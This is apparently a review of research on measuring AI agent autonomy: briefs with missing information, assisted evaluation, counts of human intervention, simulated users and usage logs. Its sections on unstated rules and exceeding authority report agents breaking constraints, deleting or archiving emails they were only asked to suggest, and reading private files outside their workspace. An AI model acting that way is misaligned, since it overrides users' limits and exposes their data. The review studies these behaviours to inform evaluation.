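Their procedure has three stages. A language model first splits a complete brief into segments, labels each as goal, constraint, input or context, and gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how likely the agent is to fail without the segment, and guessability is how easily it could infer the segment from the rest. The two scores give an order of priority for removal:

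priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A segment with criticality 1 and guessability 0.5 gets a priority of 0.5, and one that the agent could easily guess gets 0. In the second stage, the model writes a new brief without one or two of the segments. It can also replace a segment with vague words such as "the file", but the published set uses only deletion.

In the third stage, agents attempt each new brief several times, and the results determine the brief's class. The last column of the table shows how the classes apply to the contracts task.

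| Class | Result of the trials | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | The brief omits the manager's wish to leave out the catering contract |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the outcomes vary | The brief omits the cut-off date, and some runs guess three months |
| Benign | Runs succeed and all end in the same state | The brief omits the folder, and every run finds it |
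| New task | Every run does the same thing, which satisfies the altered brief but not the original | The brief omits the rule about automatic renewals, and every run lists them |

The team discards the new tasks. If the brief asks for all the contracts, an agent that lists them all has made no mistake.

The final set has 285 altered briefs from three benchmarks: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many external tools, 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. Of the altered briefs, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Agents attempted each brief three times without being able to ask questions and three times with a simulated user. This user was a language model that had access to the removed segments and answered questions only about them. The next table gives the results for two of the five models, counting a brief as solved if at least one of the three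 attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Model | Full brief | Segments removed | Removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

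The two models differ most on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 11%. With prompts that left out information, Sonnet did better than GPT-5.2 when the models could not ask questions, but worse when they could.

The drops in the table don't measure the usual effect of a vague brief, because the team chose how many outcome-critical briefs to include. The team also kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that GPT-5.2 and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts, which guaranteed those three models a score of 100% with full briefs. The team didn't use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to select tasks, so its fall from 87% to 39% is the fairer figure.

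The classes have a similar limitation. They are based on whether particular agents succeeded without being given a fact, and a more persistent agent might find that fact on its own. Whether a fact counts as "outcome-critical" therefore depends partly on which agents were tested.

One sentence about the user changed how often an agent asked questions. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, and its checkpoint score rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. Counting questions to measure autonomy therefore partly measures what the agent has been told about its user.

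### Full, hidden and interactive briefs

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three conditions on 500 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, which people had already checked for sufficient information. In the full condition, the agent received the original issue. In the hidden condition, it received a summary that GPT-4o was told to make too abstract for an agent to solve the issue. In the interactive condition, it received the same summary but had to question a simulated user who knew the original.

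All six models did significantly better with questions than without, but significantly worse than with the full issue. At best, questions raised the number of solved issues by 74% over the hidden condition. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own success rate in the full condition, while Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

These percentages are for agents that had to ask questions. In a second experiment, the agents received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask. An ideal agent would ask only about the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time with neutral instructions and 89% with strong encouragement to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it was right half the time. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked unnecessary questions on 95% of the full issues.

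In the interactive condition, the simulated user knew everything in the full brief and also which files needed changing. An agent could also find those files by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues where it got the file locations from the user and 37.9% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2% and 60.8%, which is consistent with a model that searches better needing this help less. But the models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may not have been equally hard.

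The more efficient agents distinguished between information they could find in the code and information they had to ask for. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions per issue about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked about six questions at once, including some it could have answered by reading the code. A simple count of questions would overstate how much Qwen needed to ask, because it asked more mostly as a result of not having explored the code yet.

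### Unstated goals and unstated rules

An agent can also complete a task while breaking a rule that the prompt didn't state. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured completion and compliance separately in *AM-Bench*. For each of 48 computer tasks, they wrote a full brief and six altered versions, each with the goal, context or constraints made ambiguous or left out. They ran all seven versions three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The table covers the full briefs and the three versions with missing information.

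| Missing from the brief | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the brief omitted the constraints, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke at least one constraint. The evaluator still enforced them all. An agent might, for example, read a profile that the full brief had put off limits. By the standard in *Relic*, which rejects hidden requirements, a score of zero here doesn't measure how well an agent works alone. It does indicate a risk for users who forget to mention a rule, because they won't find out from the finished work that the agent broke it.

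Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal usually counted as a failure. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the same system's average result under the full brief. This raised the success rate with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints, the rate reached only 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about constraints they had no reason to suspect. These estimates are on the high side because they assume that one question would recover the full brief.

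*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines what agents damage when they guess, using 69 groups of tasks in running and deploying software. It varies how clear the user's intention is, how precisely the instruction identifies its target, and how far the effects of an action could spread, while keeping the environment and the correct safe action the same. Across five configurations of widely used coding agents, unclear targets were the main source of actions on the wrong target. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. An ordinary success rate would count both deleting the wrong database and stopping to ask which database to delete as failures.

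### Why the results differ

The effect of a shorter brief ranges from zero to more than 60 percentage points. The next table orders some of the results by size and shows whether the agent could have found the missing information.

| What the brief lost | Could the agent find it? | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Directions through a mobile app (GraceBench) | Usually, on the screen | +0.9 points |
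| Formal tone, for bug fixes (*RealSWE*) | Nothing was missing | 0.0 |
| Context, environment details and reproduction steps (*RealSWE*) | Often, by running the code | −1.8 |
| Desired behaviour (*RealSWE*) | Sometimes, by inference | −8.0 |
| Program output and installation recipe (*CORE-Bench*) | Yes, with a lot of work | −39 |
| One or two facts (*LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas) | Often not, by selection | −48 |
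| The goal (*AM-Bench*) | Rarely | −64 |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the exact order of their results means little, but the availability of the missing information explains much of the pattern. *CORE-Bench* is the main exception, because the missing material was so hard to rebuild that 2024 agents mostly failed. Milsom's result falls between these cases because GPT-4o often overlooked files that were easy to reach.

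Grading explains another part of the differences. In GraceBench, both instructions led to the same goal, and the agent could reach it by any route. In *AM-Bench*, the evaluator judged agents against the original goal even when the brief no longer stated it.

Agents' baseline performance also limits the effect an experiment can show. Weinberger and Hozez's agents solved almost every task, which left little room for any prompt to improve their results. *LHAW* deliberately used tasks that agents could solve with complete information, so scores could fall a long way when information was withheld.

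### Brevity as a measure of autonomy

The best argument for scoring agents on short briefs is that people write short briefs. If 88% of real requests contain little more than a problem statement, a benchmark with two-page briefs will inflate every agent's score and may lead users to choose the wrong agent. In *RealSWE*, MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second when the briefs became realistic. Employers also value colleagues who can start from a single line, and it seems odd not to give agents credit for the same ability.

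That argument supports testing agents on short briefs, but such a test measures resourcefulness, which is a capability. A brief's length is also a poor guide to how much the agent decides for itself. Stating the task twice doubles the length without removing any of the agent's decisions. Deleting the desired behaviour from a bug report may leave the agent with a decision to make, or it may only make the agent guess a fact.

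A correct guess can also come from memory. In the hidden condition of *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder had to repair code that interpreted two-digit years, using a summary that didn't give the intended rule. The model assumed that the existing cut-off was wrong and wrote a correct repair based on internet standards it recalled. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that such assumptions may inflate scores in this condition, and that some models may have seen the original issues in training. This run would count as highly autonomous if judged by the length of its prompt, but the same behaviour could have produced a confident mistake on a less familiar project.

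Rankings based on short briefs are also unstable, because they depend on which information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models with full briefs but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with full briefs and first when the goal was missing. A tester who removed goals would rank the models differently from one who removed constraints, yet both could say they had tested autonomy from minimal prompts.

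Prompt length alone therefore can't measure autonomy. A short prompt is informative when the tester has listed what it leaves out, checked that the agent could find or choose each missing part, and made sure that the grader accepts every reasonable choice. GraceBench comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its concise instructions state the goal but not how to reach it, so success is fair evidence that an agent can work out a method for itself.

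## Experiments that vary or count human help

A shorter brief changes what an agent knows when it starts work. Researchers can also keep the brief fixed and vary how much help the agent gets afterwards, or let people help as they like and record the help they give. Both methods test the other half of Milsom's definition, minimal intervention. The results depend heavily on who helps and what the researchers count as help.

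### Assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out its assisted evaluation as a series of rounds on a set of benchmark tasks, with a standby user who logs the help. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, T, and adds one kind of help per round until the agent reaches it:

1. Run the agent on the tasks without any help. If its success rate is at least T, it is at level 5, where the user only observes.
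2. If not, run the tasks again with a user who approves or rejects the agent's proposals. An agent that now reaches T is at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and states preferences. Success at this point means level 3.
4. Next, the user also does part of the work and can take over. Success means level 2.
5. If even that is not enough, the user leads and the agent assists on request, which is level 1.

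Feng and colleagues describe the first three rounds explicitly, and the last two follow from their description of the user's roles. An evaluator who expects an agent to be rated level 3 can save money by starting at that level and then adding or removing help.

The level depends on the tasks and on T as well as on the agent. Suppose an evaluator tests one agent on a routine set of office tasks and on a hard set, with these invented success rates:

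| Help available | Routine tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 35% |
| Approvals | 85% | 48% |
| Approvals and advice | 93% | 72% |
| Shared work | 97% | 88% |
| User leads | 99% | 96% |

With the threshold T at 80%, the agent is at level 5 on the routine tasks and level 2 on the hard ones. With T at 90%, those levels fall to 3 and 1. The agent's model, tools and brief are the same throughout, so a certificate would have to include the tasks and the threshold along with the level.

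Feng and colleagues also don't make clear whether T applies to the average across tasks or to each task. They place an agent at level 5 if it achieves at least T "on all main tasks". If T applies to each task, one hard task could lower an otherwise reliable agent's rating by several levels.

The procedure fits awkwardly with their own definition of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a better model with the same controls would need less help and get a higher level. The strong agent from the contracts example, which waits for approval before every step, would stall in the first round and pass in the second. That would put it at level 4, even though its constant requests are typical of level 1. The procedure measures the least help an agent needs to do a particular job well enough, which would be useful to a buyer whether or not it is called autonomy.

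*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents for chemistry, defines a system's level of autonomy only relative to a stated domain and a required reliability. The level still depends on tasks and thresholds, but the definition makes that dependence explicit.

### The closest attempt so far

No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent were still recommending that evaluations measure the human involvement an agent requests.

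The nearest attempt, from supply-chain research, is *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had agents play the beer distribution game, in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from each other and pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. They rewrote Feng and colleagues' five levels as instructions. At level 1, for example, they told the agent that the user should be in charge at all times. Each company played 12 games at each level while the other three stayed at level 3, for 240 games in total. When an agent consulted its user, a simple program always replied "approved".

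This reverses the assisted evaluation, because the researchers set the level in advance and then measured what the agent did. Their autonomy score (AS) combines the initiative rate (IR), the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, with the consultation rate (CR), the share on which it consulted the user:

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. An agent can raise its score by splitting the same work into more tasks. Suppose it starts with three tasks, creates three more and consults the user on two of the six. With equal weights, it scores (0.50 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.58. If it instead creates 17 more tasks for the same work and still consults the user on only two of the 20, it scores (0.85 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.875.

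Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, and the results for the other two companies were inconclusive. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies near the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. The experiment can't show this, because its user approved everything and so provided no oversight.

Their analysis also relates costs to the measured score rather than the level the researchers assigned, and the measured score depends on how the game went. A company in trouble might consult its user more often and also lose more money. Comparing costs across the five prompts would avoid this problem.

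### Four ways to count help

In *CowPilot* (2025), Ou, Huq and colleagues built a browser extension that lets a person and an agent share a task. The agent proposes a step, such as clicking a link, and carries it out after five seconds unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, take some steps and then hand back control. Each pause counts as one intervention, however many steps the person takes.

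The researchers tested two models on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | 48% | 4% |
| Success with help | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Steps taken by the person | 1.14 of 7.50 (15%) | 4.15 of 8.92 (47%) |
| Tasks the agent itself finished | 52% | 5% |

Llama needed 1.6 times as many interventions as GPT-4o but 3.6 times as many human steps, because people had more to do each time they took over. Its 81% success rate with help was mostly due to those people, since Llama could do almost nothing alone and people working without any agent succeeded 89% of the time. Someone who saw only the 81% success rate and the 1.15 interventions per task might think Llama was fairly independent.

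Three of the paper's authors served as helpers. They knew the system well and could probably spot a failing agent sooner than an ordinary user. The counts also leave out the time helpers spent watching. GPT-4o took 6.36 steps per task, so a helper could spend about half a minute checking its proposals without adding to the count.

Li and colleagues propose a ratio that concerns only compulsory involvement:

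human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential workflow decisions

A mandatory gate is a point where the ordinary work can't continue without a person, such as when a chemist has to verify a protocol before a laboratory robot runs it. Monitoring, later inspection, an emergency stop and constraints set at the start don't count as gates.

These measures can rank the same two runs in opposite orders. Suppose two runs of the contracts task each take 60 steps and involve 20 consequential decisions. In the first, the manager notices that the agent has misread the renewal dates, pauses it and spends 30 minutes repairing the spreadsheet, which takes 12 of the 60 steps. In the second, the agent takes all 60 steps but has to ask for approval ten times, and the manager clicks "yes" after about five seconds each time.

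| Measure | One long correction | Ten one-click approvals | Run that looks more autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | 1 | 10 | Long correction |
| Human share of steps | 12/60 = 20% | 0/60 = 0% | Approvals |
| Human minutes | 30 | 0.8 | Approvals |
| Mandatory gates per consequential decision | 0/20 = 0 | 10/20 = 0.5 | Long correction |

Human minutes are the best guide to staffing costs, for the same reason that robot researchers measured neglect time. The share of steps is a rough guide to who did the work. The gate ratio mainly describes granted autonomy, and an evaluator could estimate it from the harness without timing anyone. A count of interventions is mostly useful for predicting how often the agent will interrupt someone.

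Every measure also depends on what raters count. If each approval counted as a human step, the second run's human share would be 10/70, or 14%. If a rater grouped the 20 decisions into ten larger ones, the run's gate ratio would double to 1. Even at a ratio of 1, people might still approve by reflex, the "approval fatigue" that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes.

Some of the human work happens outside the run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, found that developers configure agents in advance to prevent specific mistakes, revise plans with them before they start and review the results afterwards. None of the figures in the table include this human work.

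A different approach is to classify interventions by purpose. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a language model rate each run from 1 to 5. The rating falls when the user has to steer, for example by redirecting the agent or making it redo a step, but not when the agent asks for essential information that only the user has. Asking whether to include the catering contract would therefore not lower an agent's rating. But the lowest rating is "did not complete", so the scale still combines independence with success.

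### Approval always, sometimes or never

In *CowPilot*, people stepped in when the agent struggled, so the amount of help depended on how hard the task was. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the agent's permissions in each condition and randomly assigning people to conditions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, varied how much control 450 participants had over an agent. The agent wrote messages on each participant's behalf in a group chat, either with colleagues about the week's work or with relatives about a trip. One group had to approve or edit every message. A second group did so only when a detector flagged potentially sensitive information, and the agent sent the rest itself. The third group could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all the personal information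 participants had supplied, only the parts they were willing to share, or none.

Participants who approved only flagged messages reported less concern about privacy and more trust than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control and were better at identifying leaks of private information. Concern, trust and willingness to use the agent didn't differ significantly between participants who could only watch and those who approved every message.

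The group with the most approvals neither felt most in control nor caught the most leaks. A plausible reason is that people read more carefully when an agent seldom asks for approval. The detector and its warnings worked the same way in every group, so the warnings alone don't explain the difference.

Random assignment and largely scripted conversations also make task difficulty an unlikely explanation. But the study mainly measured people's reactions to one short chat, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent works better or worse with fewer approvals.

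### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents sometimes do more than their users have allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent lists some but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. The user loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

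The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases of this kind and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counts as completion, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. The software didn't block those actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

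Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), but the harness could make a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of successfully completed runs.

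Zhang, Li and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This claim is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and each task puts the agent under some pressure to do so. However, they counted only the actions they had listed beforehand, so the agents may have overstepped in other ways.

The agent could consult a simulated user, who accepted proposals within the authorized limits, refused the others and never volunteered what the limits were. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded the limits in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained clear after adjusting for model, harness, effort and type of task (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75).

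This association doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easy to notice. Making the user available in a random half of the runs would be a better test.

An agent can also lower its intervention count by overstepping. If it deletes an email without asking, the log records no intervention, but its exercised autonomy is higher only because it took more autonomy than the user granted.

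### How the helper changes the result

Many experiments use simulated users because people are slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

The simulated customers were usually easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give their names, email addresses and order numbers upfront, while a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite and less likely to accuse the agent. About 29% of the messages from people were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o.

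The biggest problem for a study of autonomy is that users supply details before the agent asks for them. An agent has less reason to ask questions if its user volunteers everything, so it will appear to need less help, much as if someone had given it a longer brief.

Agents succeeded less often with the four models trained specially to imitate people or users than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on challenging tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

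A 9-point error could change the result of an assisted evaluation. In the invented example, the agent reached 93% on routine tasks with approvals and advice. A different simulated user might have lowered that to 84%, which would move the agent from level 3 to level 2 if T is 90%. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

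A realistic helper can still be so skilled that evaluators credit the agent with the helper's work. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested one agent system, based on GPT-4o, on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The researchers ran it alone and with two simulated helpers:

| Helper | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | (not possible) |
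| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with extra information, including a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

In the last row, with the stronger model as helper, the agent solved about 20 more tasks than it did alone, though it asked for help in only about seven. At least 13 of the extra successes must have come from something other than the help it requested, so the row may not describe an agent that can do half the tasks and needs help with only a tenth of them.

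The helpers also commented on the agent's plan before it started work and supplied an answer whenever it failed to give one. The well-informed helper provided the final answer in 18% of tasks (about 29). An evaluator who counted only requests for help would miss both the comments and the supplied answers.

### Agents that do not ask

An agent may go without help because it doesn't need any, or because it fails to ask. Success rates don't reliably separate these cases. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that would have asked about it. Correct guesses are too rare to make most runs succeed, though. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues report that coding agents solved 80% to 90% of tasks within three attempts when they had full information,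 but only about 30% at best when they had to ask a person for part of it.

To tell whether an agent that rarely asks for help rarely needs it, a tester has to know which tasks the agent fails alone. Suppose two agents each ask for help on 5 tasks out of 100. Without help, one would have failed only those 5, while the other would have failed 40, including the 5. Both have the same intervention count, but the first asked on every task where it needed help and the second on only one in eight.

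The figures for *Magentic-UI* allow a rough estimate of how often the agent asked for help when it needed it. Without help, the agent failed about 113 of the 162 tasks. With the well-informed helper available, it asked for help on about 16. Even if it would otherwise have failed all 16, it asked on only about one in seven of the tasks where it needed help. It probably needed help on somewhat fewer than 113 tasks, because the helper's comments on the plan may have solved some problems in advance.

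Assisted evaluation works badly for agents that never ask for help if the standby user waits for a request. Such an agent will do about equally well in every round. If its success rate is below T, it ends up at level 1, the same as an agent that needs constant direction. A standby user who steps in without being asked would avoid this, but the tester would then also be measuring that user's judgement.

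The authorisation study also shows that counting questions alone can give a misleading measure of an agent's independence. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before finishing in 8.3% of runs, the least of the four models, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6%. But Gemini completed 83.1% of the tasks, compared with about 95% for each of the others. In one run, a user asked Gemini to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

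## Observed autonomy in everyday use

In everyday use, people choose the task, write their own prompts and decide when to step in. Logs of this use show how much autonomy people grant and how much agents exercise, but task difficulty is not controlled. Most of these logs belong to the companies that sell the agents, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude models. The Claude Code data includes complete sessions, so researchers can follow a piece of work from the first prompt to the last. The API data covers far more kinds of work but includes only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file), because Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's calls into a session.

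### Turn duration

Turn duration is the time from when Claude Code starts working on a turn to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Nearly every percentile below the 99th also stayed about the same, so the growth was limited to a very small share of use. Anthropic reasonably considers these rare turns the most revealing because they show the most ambitious uses, but an extreme percentile also depends on how many short turns are in the data. Suppose users make 100,000 turns a week, and 100 last longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then about 45 minutes. If newcomers add another 100,000 short turns, the 99.9th percentile falls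 to the length of the 200th-longest turn, even though nobody has changed how they work.

Something like this may have happened in early 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6. The rebound is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's point that turns had lengthened smoothly across releases. But the user base was changing so quickly that one rebound doesn't show that the new model caused it.

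Speed also affects measured autonomy. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on generating output, the same work would take 18 minutes in fast mode. Similarly, an agent that divides an hour's work equally among three subagents (helper agents that run in parallel) could finish in 20 minutes. In both cases the agent does the same work without help, but its measured autonomy falls by more than half.

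### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it run without asking. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as steadily growing trust, but notes that some users may be changing a default they never liked.

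The rise may also reflect which users stay. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would distinguish growing trust from this selection effect.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. This is consistent with experienced users giving the agent more freedom, because someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt to stop a mistake. They can interrupt more often and still intervene far less overall. For example, a new user might approve 20 actions and never interrupt, while an experienced user might let the agent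 run without approvals and interrupt once.

Experienced users might also interrupt a larger share of turns because they give the agent longer jobs, even if they watch it no more closely. A user who interrupts 5% of two-minute turns and 10% of four-minute turns interrupts equally often per minute of work.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were:

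| Why the user interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
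| To take the next step personally | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In at least 19% of interruptions (the last three rows), the user had what they needed, wanted to do the next part themselves or had changed their mind. These interruptions provide little evidence about whether the agent could have continued. The largest group is harder to interpret because it combines corrections, which suggest the agent made a mistake, with cases where the user supplied context the agent may have had no way of finding.

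Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is uncertain. But the counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Claude judged each session's complexity and whether it had succeeded. The two trends are more persuasive together than either is alone, because less supervision by itself would probably not have made the agent more successful.

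However, the success figure covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session. That average would fall if staff brought more easy work to the agent or split the same work into more sessions. Employees of an AI company are also unusually well placed to learn what its agent can do.

### Human involvement in tool calls

Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on its public API for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. For highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the figure was 67%. Claude estimated task complexity and human involvement from the context of each call, including the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions.

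Anthropic's staff checked some of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a person whose message the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper bounds, but acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later, outside the data it can see. Counting that review would raise the percentages, so they are upper bounds only on the involvement visible in the transcripts.

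A sample of tool calls also gives long runs more weight. An agent that makes 500 calls after one prompt counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single call. The 67% therefore can't be read as the share of complex jobs in which a person took part. A person might have checked every such job at the end, after hundreds of calls that nobody looked at.

### The autonomy score from 1 to 10

For 998,481 tool calls from the API, Anthropic also had Claude rate autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score means that the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it appears to operate independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group:

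| Group of tool calls | Average autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 |
| Meeting reminders sent automatically | 7.6 |
| Bug fixes deployed to live web applications | 4.8 |
| Patient records retrieved for a user | 3.2 |
| Reactive chemicals moved in a laboratory | 2.9 |

Anthropic did not define each score, so Claude relied on its general judgement. This let Claude consider circumstances the researchers hadn't anticipated, but it also means a score is almost meaningless unless it is compared with another, such as a 7.6 with a 4.8.

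The order of the groups suggests that the score mostly reflects whether a person is present. An automatic reminder involves few decisions, and a routine check may follow a script, yet both score far higher than repairing a live application. Like the washing machine in the ALFUS report, these agents do simple jobs unsupervised. A safety team can use the score to decide where to look for unsupervised agents, but it poorly measures how much those agents decide for themselves.

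Anthropic validated Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, and allowed Claude to answer that something could not be inferred. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading customers' transcripts, so they couldn't directly check the scores Claude gave them. Claude also couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones, so some of the cryptocurrency trades may never have happened.

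### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines more directly how much an agent decides, which neither elapsed time nor the number of interruptions shows. It uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a language model lists the meaningful decisions and sorts them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). The model then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

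In the contracts task, suppose the manager sets the three-month cut-off and excludes automatic renewals, while the agent decides to write to each department separately. The manager has made two of the three planning decisions, or 67%. If the manager also dictates one formula in the spreadsheet and the agent makes three other choices about how to build it, the manager has made one of the four execution decisions, or 25%.

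On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. This is the best available evidence about latitude in everyday use. It suggests that most users keep control of the goal and delegate the method, a division that no single autonomy score could show.

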